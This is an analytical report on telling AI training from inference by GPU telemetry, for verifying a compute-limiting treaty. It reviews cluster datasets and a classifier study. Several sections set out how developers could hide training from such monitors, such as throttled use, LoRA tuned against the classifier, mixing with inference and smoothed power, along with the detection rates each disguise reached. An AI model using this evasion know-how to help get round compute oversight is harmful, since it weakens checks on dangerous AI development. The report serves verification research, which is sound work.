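Training needs more memory than inference because it must hold gradients and optimizer data as well as weights. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) puts the minimum at 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB here, compared with 2 GB for the weights alone. Activations add 7 to 43 GB, depending on how many the developer recomputes. But serving software often reserves most of a GPU's memory for caches, so a GPU running inference can show higher memory use than one running training. Developers can also keep optimizer data in the host's memory, which lowers the GPU's memory reading but adds traffic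 over PCIe.

The figure for link traffic assumes that each of eight GPUs trains on its own batch. To combine their gradients and distribute the updated weights, each GPU must send and receive about 3.5 GB per step. According to *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024), the volume is typically 1.5 times as high if the GPUs also divide the weights among themselves. The exchange might last only about 10 milliseconds, but averaging hides it less than it hides the update, because NVLink readings give the number of bytes moved. On links that are otherwise quiet, 3.5 GB in a second stands out.

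Inference also uses the links when a model is too large for one GPU. If eight GPUs share the work of every layer, they must exchange activations twice per layer. Each GPU would then send about 19 GB during prefill of 65,536 tokens, more than five times as much as in the gradient exchange. The timing may be more informative than the volume, because training must exchange gradients and updated weights at every step and inference does not.

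### The roofline sweep

Engineers often compare workloads with a roofline plot, which shows how fast a chip can compute at each level of arithmetic intensity. As NVIDIA explains, memory bandwidth limits workloads with low intensity, and the chip's peak arithmetic rate limits those with high intensity. On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, the two limits meet at about 295 operations per byte. In the example, training has an intensity of up to about 1,600 and prefill about 1,500, both well above that point. Decode is far below it, at 32 without the cache and about 9 with it.

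Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL, a 94 GB version of the chip, and compared them with training runs. Arithmetic intensity fell within the range of the training runs in 101 of the 286 configurations (35.3%).

| Workload | Configurations | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model prefill | 115 | With 32-bit numbers, almost exactly matched training |
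| Inference with convolutional image models | 95 | Entered training's range as the batch size grew |
| Language-model decode | 30 | Memory traffic from the cache kept intensity low |
| Inference with transformer image models | 19 | Entered the range even with one image at a time |
| Models with compressed weights | 18 | Changing the number format shifted the intensity without changing the task |
| Forward pass of a training program, without the backward pass or update | 9 | The closest to training in what it computes |

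If none of the decode configurations fell within the range, as the description suggests, the overlap among the other 256 was 39%. The researchers chose difficult cases, so neither percentage is a false-alarm rate for a real data center. The models were also small, and the training runs used 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large language models usually train with 16-bit numbers. The conclusion still agrees with the calculation for prefill, which would look like training in a 16-bit program too. Rahman and Tajdari therefore built a classifier that also uses changes over time.

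### Three times the energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that developers cannot hide the energy that training uses. Because training takes three times the arithmetic, they expect it to use about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. A developer can spread that energy use over time or do less training, but cannot remove the backward pass and still train the model in the usual way. The factor of three comes from counting operations, not measuring energy per token.

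The argument works for prefill. If the H100 in the example draws 600 watts during both training and prefill, it uses about 600 joules to train on 65,536 tokens and about 200 joules to prefill them. But a verifier who sees 600 joules used in a second cannot tell whether the chip trained on 65,536 tokens or prefilled about 197,000.

Model size matters as much as token count. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion operations per token, and so does inference with a 3-billion-parameter model. To apply the factor of three, a verifier would need both the model size and the token count, and the operator may be the only source for either.

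The argument applies less well to decode, because decode uses the chip less efficiently. In the example, training takes about 15 microseconds of GPU time per token, while decode takes about 19 without a cache and 68 with a 1,000-token cache. Generating a token with that cache therefore uses more energy than training on one, unless the chip draws less than about a quarter as much power during decode as during training. Equal token counts produce the predicted ratio only if the chip processes tokens with similar efficiency in both workloads.

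The argument is more useful for checking a specific claim. Suppose an operator declares that the H100 spent an hour on prefill with the 1-billion-parameter model. At 40% of peak, it should have processed about 710 million tokens, but only about 240 million if it was training instead. A verifier with independent evidence of the token count, such as customers' bills, could notice the shortfall. Without that evidence, a verifier can still use total energy to limit how much training could have taken place, but not to show that any did.

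### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and an optimizer update then makes the better answers more likely. The generation phase is inference, although its only purpose is to train the model.

Decode is so inefficient that generation takes more GPU time than training, although it is only a quarter of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. With the per-token times above, generation takes 55% of the GPU time without the cache and 82% with it.

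Published measurements cover a similar range. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. In the paper's own tests, generation took 49%, and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) also reports 70% for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint on generation.

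The share of step time that goes to generation can change within a single project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for two Cantonese models. In the first stage, generation took 23% of the step time for the 30-billion-parameter model, and training took 41%. In the second stage, generation took 87% for that model and 81% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Many developers run generation and training on different machines. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that used 20 servers for generation and 8 for training. The training servers spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The report estimates that generation used about 5 times as much computing as training, although the server counts and waiting time imply about 10 times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the report gives about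 14 times.

At larger scale, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a maximum configured capacity of 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training. A verifier could classify every GPU correctly and still label 82% of them as inference, even though all were helping to train a model. Under a treaty that counts reinforcement learning as training, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, a verifier would need to know that the two groups of GPUs belonged to the same run.

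The generating machines may be hard to distinguish from a commercial service. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), they run standard serving software. Beam's rollouts included long tasks in which the model used tools, and for much of the run its inference GPUs processed more new input tokens (prefill) than they generated (decode). A company serving AI agents to its customers would probably have a similar mixture of prefill and decode.

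Frequent weight updates are one possible sign of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller system, with 8 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, in which the trainer sends updated weights to the generating GPUs after every optimizer step. A commercial service has much less reason to replace its weights so often. A full 16-bit copy of a model of Beam's size is about a terabyte, so frequent updates should appear in the network records as large, repeated transfers.

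Uneven answer lengths may produce another pattern. If the system waits for every answer before it updates the model, a few long ones can delay the update. In the *CantoneseLLM v2* project, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. As the shorter answers finish, the batch shrinks and tensor activity should fall, then rise again when training begins. Systems that start new answers as soon as old ones finish, as Olmo 3's did, would largely remove this pattern.

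Some systems use the same GPUs for inference and training. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), every GPU alternates between the two, so the trainer does not have to send weights to a separate group of machines. During inference, the optimizer data sits in the host's memory, so the GPU's memory reading does not include it. A verifier who sampled a GPU only while it was generating would see ordinary inference. Continuous records would be more likely to capture the training phases and the PCIe traffic as data moved between the host and the GPU.

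## What counters show on working clusters

Calculation gives the readings that an idealized program should produce. Jobs on a working cluster also load data, wait for one another, crash and sit idle, and a verifier has to interpret the readings that result. Several research groups have recorded such jobs on clusters where nobody had a reason to disguise their work.

### A month of jobs on Perlmutter

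Perlmutter is a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with four A100s in each of its 1,792 GPU servers. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Perlmutter's DCGM readings for March 2025. The monitoring software sampled each GPU every 10 seconds, and users could not change that rate. Each sample recorded the time and server but not the job number, so the researchers matched the samples to the job scheduler's log.

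The study then removed staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs with average GPU utilization below 1%, which left 75,703 jobs. These exclusions suit research on ordinary use, but a verifier could not adopt them because staff jobs and very short jobs can also contain training.

The researchers used the roofline method to judge whether arithmetic or memory limited each job. For every sample, they estimated arithmetic intensity from the activity readings and the chip's peak speeds for arithmetic and memory. They labeled a sample compute-bound if its intensity exceeded the ratio of peak arithmetic speed to peak memory speed, and memory-bound otherwise. They then gave each job the label that most of its samples had.

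The peak speeds appear on both sides of this comparison, so they cancel out. A sample counts as compute-bound whenever the pipeline's activity is higher than DRAM activity, even if both are close to zero. As in the earlier H100 example, this test could help a verifier rule out decode, but not prefill.

On Perlmutter, 81% of jobs were classified as memory-bound based on their use of FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific simulation. A language model that trains with 16-bit numbers does almost no FP64 arithmetic, so it would be classified as memory-bound however busy its matrix units were. Tests based on other number formats gave similar proportions, but each can misclassify jobs that use a different format in the same way. About 44% of the jobs used FP64 alone, and only 28% made measurable use of the matrix units. Perlmutter mostly runs scientific work, so the proportion of memory-bound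 jobs could be quite different in an AI data center.

The study also measured how evenly each job used its GPUs. For each minute, it divided the GPUs' average utilization by that of the busiest GPU, then subtracted the result from 1. Four equally busy GPUs score 0, while one busy GPU and three idle ones score 0.75.

| Job's average GPU utilization | Share of jobs with an imbalance below 0.30 |
|---|---|
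| Under 30% | 34% |
| 30% to 70% | 86% |
| Over 70% | 97.1% |

An even spread of work across GPUs is weak evidence of training. Training on several GPUs usually gives each one a similar amount of work, but almost every busy job on Perlmutter was also even, whatever it was computing. Jobs that used only the matrix units were the least even group, with a median imbalance of 0.56. Their average GPU utilization was 20%, which suggests that many were small or experimental. Some of the unevenness across the cluster was waste, because Perlmutter assigns whole servers and 12% of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs.

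Median GPU utilization fell to about 20% for jobs on 512 GPUs or more, plausibly because the GPUs spent longer waiting for one another.

Memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with similar GPU-hours (number of GPUs times running time), which suggests that energy is not a direct measure of arithmetic. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because the FP64 test classifies high-power AI jobs as memory-bound.

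Cankur and colleagues did not label jobs as training or inference. They could not release the readings for others to label because the readings come from a US Department of Energy site.

### The MIT Supercloud challenge

An older dataset does have labels. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released readings from 3,430 jobs that they ran and labeled on a cluster of V100 GPUs. The jobs covered 26 neural network architectures, including image models, small language models and networks that process graphs.

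A contestant's program had to name the architecture from 60 seconds of readings from one GPU, sampled about nine times a second. Each sample contained seven basic measurements: GPU and memory utilization, memory used and free, two temperatures, and power.

| Part of the job sampled | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| First 60 seconds | 83.17% |
| Middle 60 seconds | 93.02% |
| 60 seconds at random | 90.90% |

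The best method for the middle of the job was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Its input was 28 numbers describing how much each reading varied and how the readings varied together. Accuracy was lower at the start of the job, probably because loading and preparing data looks much the same for any model.

The scores show that even basic readings contain a lot of information about a workload, but not that the readings can identify training, because every labeled job was a training job. The scores may also be too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 records, and the researchers do not say whether they kept all the records from each job together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, a classifier could have scored well by matching test records to training records from the same job.

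The contest was part of a broader Datacenter Challenge, described in *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since used the Supercloud data to forecast electricity demand. Newer records are more informative about language models.

### Clusters that develop language models

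Shanghai AI Laboratory published one of the most useful sets of records from a language-model developer. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two clusters, Seren and Kalos, with a total of 4,704 A100s. The laboratory collected DCGM readings every 15 seconds and sorted jobs by purpose, using job names and the division that submitted them.

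GPU utilization clustered at 0% and 100%, with medians of 97% on Seren and 99% on Kalos. Median SM activity was about 40% on both. An honest developer's GPUs can therefore look fully occupied when measured by utilization but more than half idle when measured by SM activity. A verifier who expected SM activity near 100% during training would miss a lot of training.

Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, made up 3.2% of the jobs on Kalos but used 94.0% of the GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test partly trained models, made up 92.9% of the jobs but used 0.8% of the GPU time. A verifier would therefore see mostly evaluation when inspecting jobs at random, but mostly pretraining when inspecting GPU-hours at random.

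Fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day, partly because pretraining often failed and had to restart. A long training run can appear in the scheduler's log as a series of shorter jobs. A rule based on finding a single job that lasts weeks would miss such a run, so the verifier would have to link the restarts.

The laboratory also took readings every millisecond while pretraining a 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs. It compared two versions of its training software, using the same model and the same amount of data per step. The newer version had higher peaks of SM activity and shorter idle periods, and ran about 16% faster. A classifier trained on the old version's pattern might not recognize the new version's, even though the developer changed the software only to save time.

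Evaluation is a form of inference, but it does not look much like a busy commercial service. In one job that tested a model's programming ability, the GPU spent 29.5% of its time waiting for the model and data to load. It then sat idle for another 19.0% while other hardware checked the programs the model had written. The laboratory served its finished models from a separate cluster that the study left out, so these records cannot show how pretraining compares with inference for customers.

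Idle periods are common elsewhere too. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) distinguishes fully idle GPUs from those that have a program loaded but are doing no work. The second state accounted for 15% of job time and 10% of the energy, because power stayed well above the idle level. A GPU that draws noticeable power while its activity counters read near zero is therefore not suspicious in itself.

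### How a practical monitor sorts workloads

Cluster staff already use counters to sort workloads automatically. The rules in the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* put each GPU into one of 12 categories every time the display refreshes. The software checks the rules in order and stops at the first match. These four matter most for AI work:

| Order | Category | Rule |
|---|---|---|
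| 2 | Tensor-heavy compute | Tensor activity at least 50% and SM activity at least 60% |
| 3 | Tensor compute | Tensor activity at least 15% and SM activity at least 40% |
| 6 | Memory-bound | DRAM activity at least 50% and SM activity below 50% |
| 7 | Compute-heavy | SM activity at least 80% |

The institute describes the tensor-heavy category as "DL training or large-scale inference" (DL is deep learning). This label is enough for the tool's users, who want to know whether a GPU is working well and what limits it. A verifier would need a further test to tell training from inference.

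The H100 example from the calculations shows the same overlap one category lower. Training and prefill both have tensor activity of 0.40 to 0.46, so both would count as "tensor compute" if SM activity was at least 40%. Decode might be classed as "compute-heavy" even though memory is its real limit. Its tensor activity is too low for the tensor categories, but its SM activity could exceed 80% because that counter includes threads waiting for memory.

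### Power profiles of training and inference

Power is easier to check from outside the chip, and several groups have compared it between training and answering prompts. Vercellino and colleagues measured power every tenth of a second on servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The GPUs and main processors in one server can draw up to 3.52 kilowatts. When a server answered prompts with a 70-billion-parameter language model, its power leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts when it was handling around 25 prompts per second. While 16 servers trained an image generator, their combined power varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, or an average of 0.75 to 3 kilowatts per server.

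Power level is a poor guide to whether a server is training, because a busy inference server can draw just as much. How power changes over time may be more useful. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, with a reading every 100 milliseconds. These were controlled runs rather than users' jobs, but each comes with a full description of its settings, which records from working clusters usually lack.

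In fine-tuning, each forward pass produced a short burst of high power, and the backward pass was longer and more variable. Power dropped sharply whenever the program stopped to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it could restart. In inference, power rose during prefill and fell during decode, but it did not fall to the idle level when the service had steady requests.

Inference could also produce a regular power pattern. When a fixed number of requests started together, they finished at about the same time and new ones replaced them together, so the pattern repeated. A verifier who looked only for regular cycles could mistake these for training steps.

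The drop at each checkpoint is more distinctive, but developers have good reasons to remove it. Shanghai AI Laboratory built a system that saves checkpoints while training continues. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that the system made checkpointing 3.6 to 58.7 times faster.

Both sets of power measurements also rely on the GPU's built-in sensor. The sensor has gaps in what it measures, so the shortest features in these records may be partly artifacts.

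Large training runs produce a stronger signal because thousands of GPUs compute and pause together. *EasyRider* (2026) describes an H100's power falling by about 80% almost instantly when the GPUs switch from computing to communicating. Vercellino and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of cloud data centers by Patel and colleagues, which found that training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peak, while inference left about 21%. Inference probably leaves more because its servers peak at different times, which keeps their combined power lower.

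Synchronized power swings may become less useful as evidence of a large training run, because operators are working to remove them. The swings can damage equipment and destabilize the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths them out by running an additional kernel, which draws up to 800 watts. It eliminated the swings on a large training cluster. *EasyRider* instead proposes a power supply for each rack of servers that would spread sudden changes over 30 seconds or more.

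With the *EasyRider* design, a meter on the grid side would record only gradual changes, while the GPU's own readings would still show the power swings. The software scheme changes how much power the GPU draws, so the GPU's built-in sensor would also record the smoothed pattern. In either case, a smooth power record would not prove that an operator was hiding something or that no training was taking place.

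### Missing data and a proposed observatory

Records of ordinary work let a verifier estimate how often a test would raise false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged just 1% of jobs could have produced about 750 false alarms on Perlmutter in a month. Estimating how often the test would catch a cheater requires experiments with deliberately disguised training, because nobody on these clusters was trying to hide what they were running.

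Honest behavior at the largest AI companies is also mostly unknown. Vercellino and colleagues note that the biggest cloud providers rarely disclose their facilities' loads, which they treat as commercially sensitive. The Shanghai records are public, but they date from 2023 and leave out inference for customers. None of these datasets provides detailed counters and a label for every job from a single cluster that runs both pretraining and a commercial inference service.

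One proposal is for publicly funded clusters to fill part of this gap by publishing labeled telemetry in a shared archive, or observatory. The reasoning is that public projects can provide both large training runs and labels for them, while leading AI companies probably won't share labels and independent researchers can label only smaller runs. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, where researchers developed the open language model Apertus.

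The proposal lists several objections to its own scheme. Outsiders cannot intercept telemetry as they could a satellite signal, so each operator would have to record it and choose to release it. A voluntary scheme would mostly reveal the behavior of organizations that nobody is worried about. It could also do harm if a company used its participation to argue that it need not accept real verification.

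The proposed observatory is meant to establish shared measurements and a public record of how real clusters behave, not to catch cheaters, so honest volunteers are enough. Their data would also help researchers estimate false-alarm rates. But a public research cluster may do little of the heavy, continuous prefill that a commercial service does, and prefill is the kind of inference that a verifier is most likely to mistake for training. The observatory would need data from at least one large inference service before its false-alarm rates could apply to the companies that a treaty would cover.

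## Laboratory tests of telling training from inference by counters

Testing a classifier against cheaters requires researchers to try to fool it themselves, as Rahman and Tajdari did in June 2026. They assume that every reading the verifier receives is true. The cheater can run any program on the GPU but cannot stop the monitoring, change a reading or substitute a recording of another job.

The assumption is reasonable for a tenant whose cloud provider collects the readings. For an operator who controls the driver, it would hold only if protected hardware collected and signed the readings.

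### Nine readings and 1,404 runs

Every second, the researchers recorded nine measurements from NVML: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They chose NVML because it works on almost any recent NVIDIA GPU without measurably slowing the workload. It also gives no access to a developer's code, data or weights, which could make companies more willing to accept monitoring.

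These inputs are crude and omit the tensor activity and DRAM activity that DCGM reports. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a monitor with more detailed readings would do at least as well. They are right in principle, because the monitor could ignore the extra readings, but a classifier with more inputs usually needs more examples to learn from.

The researchers collected about 117 GPU-hours of data on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center GPU from the generation after the H100.

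| Type of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image models, small language models, fine-tuning, and language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on several GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, with some image classification, speech recognition and image generation |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle GPUs |

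The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours of elapsed time, an average of under three minutes each, whereas pretraining a large model takes weeks. Much of the data must therefore come from the start of a job, when the program is loading its model and filling the memory. In the MIT Supercloud challenge, classifiers were less accurate in the first minute of a job than in the middle, so longer runs might have been easier to classify. But some signals from the start of a job, such as growing memory use, would be absent from most of a month-long run.

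### How the classifier reaches a label

The software divides each record into overlapping 30-second windows that start 15 seconds apart. For each window, it calculates 166 features, numbers that summarize the readings. Of these, 117 (13 for each reading) are ordinary statistics such as the average, the maximum and the spread. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely utilization, power or memory use follows its own values from 1 to 20 seconds earlier. The rest measure things such as repeating cycles in power, the share of time the GPU is idle, and how quickly memory use levels off after a job begins.

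The classifier needs features that describe change over time because, as the roofline sweep showed, arithmetic intensity alone does not always distinguish training from prefill. But one reading per second is too infrequent to show the parts of a short training step, such as the optimizer update, which lasts only 10 milliseconds in the earlier H100 example. The classifier probably relies on slower patterns, such as how steady the power draw is and when memory use grows.

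A random forest of 400 decision trees then votes on each window. Rahman and Tajdari compared it with three other methods:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.21% |
| XGBoost, which also combines decision trees | 98.14% |
| Support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between the classes | 96.19% |
| Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up | 89.81% |

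The gap between the first and last rows suggests that no weighted sum of the features identifies training well. For example, a given power level may indicate training only when combined with a certain pattern of memory use. Unlike logistic regression, the three better methods can represent such combinations.

For practical use, the researchers propose two forests in sequence, the first to separate machine learning from other work and the second to separate training from inference. The second forest uses only how the readings vary, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. It therefore depends less on the particular chip, and a cheater cannot fool it just by keeping power at a level typical of inference.

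### What 98.2% accuracy means

Rahman and Tajdari report several accuracy figures, and each answers a different question.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How often does the classifier correctly label a 30-second window from a new run of familiar work? | 98.2% |
| How often does it label permitted work as training? | 3.06% of windows |
| How accurate is it on undisguised work of a kind missing from its training data? | 97.6% on average |
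| How accurate is it on a GPU model missing from its training data? | At least 99.4% |
| How often does it detect disguised training when its training data include that disguise? | 100% |
| How often does it detect a family of disguise missing from its training data? | 95.2% on average, or 92.2% with white-box disguises |
| How often does it detect the hardest family when its training data leave that family out? | 42.6% |

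To obtain the 98.2%, the researchers divided the runs into five groups and tested each group with a classifier trained on the other four. They kept all the windows from each run in the same group, which avoids the overlap between training and test data that may have inflated the scores in the MIT Supercloud challenge. However, the training data could still contain other runs of the same programs as the test data.

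The 98.2% is best read as the accuracy on a mixture of honest work and disguises that the classifier already has examples of. The paper instead presents it as a baseline, measured without an adversary and before the researchers had trained the classifier on disguises. However, a footnote says the figure comes from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised, so the 1,396 must include nearly all the disguised runs. This agrees with the abstract, which describes the result as covering the whole corpus.

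Rahman and Tajdari report another two results that are hard to reconcile. They say the classifier is 100% accurate on new, undisguised runs when its training data include every GPU model. Yet it labeled as training 3.06% of the windows from inference and other permitted runs, all of which were undisguised. Both results could be true if the 100% figure is for whole runs, for example if each run gets the most common label among its windows, but the paper does not explain the difference. A verifier should plan for the 3.06% error rate.

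### Moving to a new GPU model

A verifier would often have to monitor chips that were not available when the classifier was built. To test whether the classifier would work on such chips, the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% on every model except the B200, where it was 99.4% according to the text and 99.80% according to the results table.

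The classifier's high score on the B200 is the most useful evidence that it would work on a new generation of data-center chips. Most of the other data-center chips had a closely related chip in the training data, since the study included two versions each of the A100 and H100. The only other chips from the B200's generation were two consumer graphics cards.

The result depends on varied training data for the classifier. A classifier trained on a single data-center GPU and tested on another was consistently more than 90% accurate. When the classifier was trained on a single consumer GPU and tested on a data-center one, accuracy often fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A verifier would need data from several kinds of data-center GPU before relying on the classifier on other GPUs.

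### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, the researchers designed disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then added examples of them to its training data. The table groups the 20 families of disguises by type. The third column shows how often a classifier trained only on undisguised work detected each family. The fourth shows the detection rate when the training data included other disguises but not the family being tested.

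| Type of disguise | Families | Detected without training on any disguise | Detected as a held-out strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily or steadily training uses the GPU | 6 | 0% to 96% | 59.1% to 100% |
| Reducing memory use | 1 | 18% | 98.2% |
| Imitating other work or mixing with it | 2 | 18% to 36% | 99.1% to 100% |
| Making training look like inference | 3 | 52% to 100% | 87.3% to 100% |
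| Combining several disguises | 2 | 19% to 100% | 97.6% to 100% |
| Disguising training that runs on several GPUs | 4 | 72% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| White-box disguises, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 42.6% to 87.4% |

A classifier trained only on honest workloads missed many disguises, including every example from one family of them. A verifier would therefore need examples of cheating, as well as records from honest clusters, to build a classifier that catches cheaters.

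The held-out tests are the most relevant to a cheater who uses a new disguise. The average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families that did not use knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. These averages weight each family equally, so they describe a cheater who picks a family at random. A cheater would be more likely to test several disguises and choose the one that worked best. Among disguises that did not use knowledge of the classifier, the most effective was a way of keeping GPU use low, which the classifier detected 59.1% of the time.

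The held-out strategies also differed in how new they were to the classifier. The four multi-GPU families use similar ideas, so the training data still contained relatives of whichever one was held out. The classifier trained only on honest work detected the hardest multi-GPU family 72% of the time, and adding examples of related disguises to its training data raised this to 100%. An unrelated disguise might be harder to detect.

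Still, the multi-GPU results are encouraging, because large training runs need many GPUs. At the rate in the earlier example, eight H100s would take about nine years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Hiding training on a single GPU therefore matters much less unless the cheater can do it on thousands at once.

Rahman and Tajdari attribute the multi-GPU results partly to the traffic that GPUs exchange over NVLink during training. But none of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could have detected it only through its effects on other readings, such as a drop in power while the GPUs wait for data. A test that included DCGM's NVLink readings would show how much measuring the traffic directly helps the classifier.

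The family that was hardest to detect combined white-box knowledge with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Its average detection rate was 42.6%, based on only three variants. LoRA leaves a fainter trace than full training because it has far fewer gradients and optimizer values to store and update. It cannot replace the pretraining of a large new model, so failing to detect it would matter less under a rule aimed only at pretraining. But it could help a developer add a dangerous skill to an existing model, and the draft treaty counts fine-tuning as training.

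### How normal is a white-box evader?

How much the white-box results matter depends on who would have access to the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call their final round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

The opposing view is that white-box access would be normal under a treaty. States that distrust one another would each want to inspect the classifier before allowing its use on their data centers, because the other side might have designed it to produce false accusations or to miss certain training runs. The agreement would therefore give both sides the classifier, so neither would need to steal it.

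This objection is persuasive for treaties, but less so for a cloud provider that monitors its own customers, because the provider can keep its classifier private. Even then, a customer could practice against a similar classifier. Rahman and Tajdari have released theirs, along with the code for their workloads, including the disguises, so that other researchers can try to defeat it. A disguise that works against the public classifier may also work against a private one built from similar data.

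Detection of white-box disguises may be worse under a treaty than the table suggests. The researchers designed these disguises using the fourth-round classifier, which detected some of them at rates as low as 6%. The rates of 42.6% and 87.4% come from a later classifier, trained on other white-box disguises, that the evader had not studied. If both sides could inspect every new version, a cheater could study the later classifier too. The 6% rate better reflects that situation, although it is for the most successful disguise rather than a typical one.

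The researchers did not run enough rounds to show whether classifiers become harder to defeat with each round or whether an evader with full access can always find another weakness. They leave this question for future work.

The verifier could publish the classifier but keep the measurement schedule secret, making a new random choice of GPUs and times for each audit. This would help against disguises that depend on knowing when the verifier will measure. It would probably help less against the LoRA family, whose signal is faint whenever the verifier measures it.

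The extra GPU time needed to hide training could also deter cheaters. If a cheater can train for only a tenth of the time, the run needs about ten times as many GPU-hours. The run that would take 1,000 H100s about 26 days at full use would take around 260 days, or need 10,000 H100s to finish in 26. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the extra GPU time makes disguise uneconomical for the largest models, but they do not report how much each disguise slowed training.

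The cost argument is also weaker for some cheaters. A state that wants a model for military reasons may be willing to pay much more than a company would. A company with many paying inference customers might lose relatively little by mixing training with inference, because the inference would earn money anyway. It would still need many more GPUs to finish the training on time, but most of their cost would be a normal business expense.

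### From one server to a data center

All the experiments ran on single servers with at most eight GPUs. The largest model had 70 billion parameters in the training runs and 671 billion in the inference runs. Training across many servers uses different network links and involves more waiting. The communication it requires may still make it distinctive, but the detection rate cannot be determined from tests with eight GPUs.

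The inference runs did not include a service that handles many users at once. Rahman and Tajdari list this among the gaps in their study, along with data processing and predictive analytics. This gap is serious because a busy service may run prefill almost continuously, so the false-positive rate could be considerably higher in a data center full of such services.

The published list of training runs does not mention reinforcement learning either. The classifier would presumably label much of its generation phase as inference, which would be wrong under the draft treaty.

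The researchers tested disguises only in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models. They did not test custom kernels, which would give a cheater more control over what the chip does from moment to moment. They also used only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. Classifiers for AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and other accelerators would need their own training data and perhaps different features.

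### False alarms on 10,000 GPUs

A false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms in a large data center. Each GPU produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, so 10,000 GPUs produce 28.8 million. If all of them are doing permitted work, the classifier will wrongly flag about 880,000 windows a day, or 88 per GPU, with about 300 GPUs flagged at any given moment.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common training is. In the study, 97.4% of the windows flagged as training were training, but the reported error rates imply that over half of the test windows came from training runs. If only 1% of a data center's windows were training, the same error rates would make only about a quarter of the flags correct.

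A verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability of training before the classifier flags a window, but this also makes disguised training easier to miss. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a cloud provider would set a higher threshold to avoid accusing honest customers, whereas a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms.

A better approach is to pool the evidence from many windows. A GPU doing permitted work would produce about 4 flags among the 120 windows in an hour. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance that it would produce at least 20 flags in an hour is roughly one in a billion. A verifier that investigated only GPUs reaching that threshold would have a false alarm about once every 14 years in a data center with 10,000 GPUs.

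This rule could also catch disguised training. The paper reports a 42.6% detection rate for the hardest family, measured over the runs that used that disguise, but doesn't make clear whether this is a share of windows or of whole runs. If it is a share of windows, a GPU using the disguise would produce about 51 flags an hour, well above the threshold. If it is a share of runs, a disguise that escaped detection at first might never be caught, however long the verifier watched, and pooling would be much less useful.

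### Why correlated errors limit pooling

In practice, the classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. If one 30-second window of an inference program resembles training, the next probably will too, because the GPU is still running the same program. In the extreme case, 3.06% of permitted programs would always look like training and the rest never would. If those programs ran on the same share of GPUs, about 306 of the 10,000 GPUs would exceed the threshold every hour, and monitoring them for longer would not clear any of them.

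Statisticians have a standard formula for the cost of such correlation. If the errors in any two of *n* windows have a correlation of ρ, the windows are worth only this many independent ones when the verifier estimates an error rate:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 120 windows in an hour are worth about 9 independent ones, and the verifier can never get the equivalent of more than 10 by adding windows. With a correlation of 0.5, the same hour is worth about 2 independent windows.

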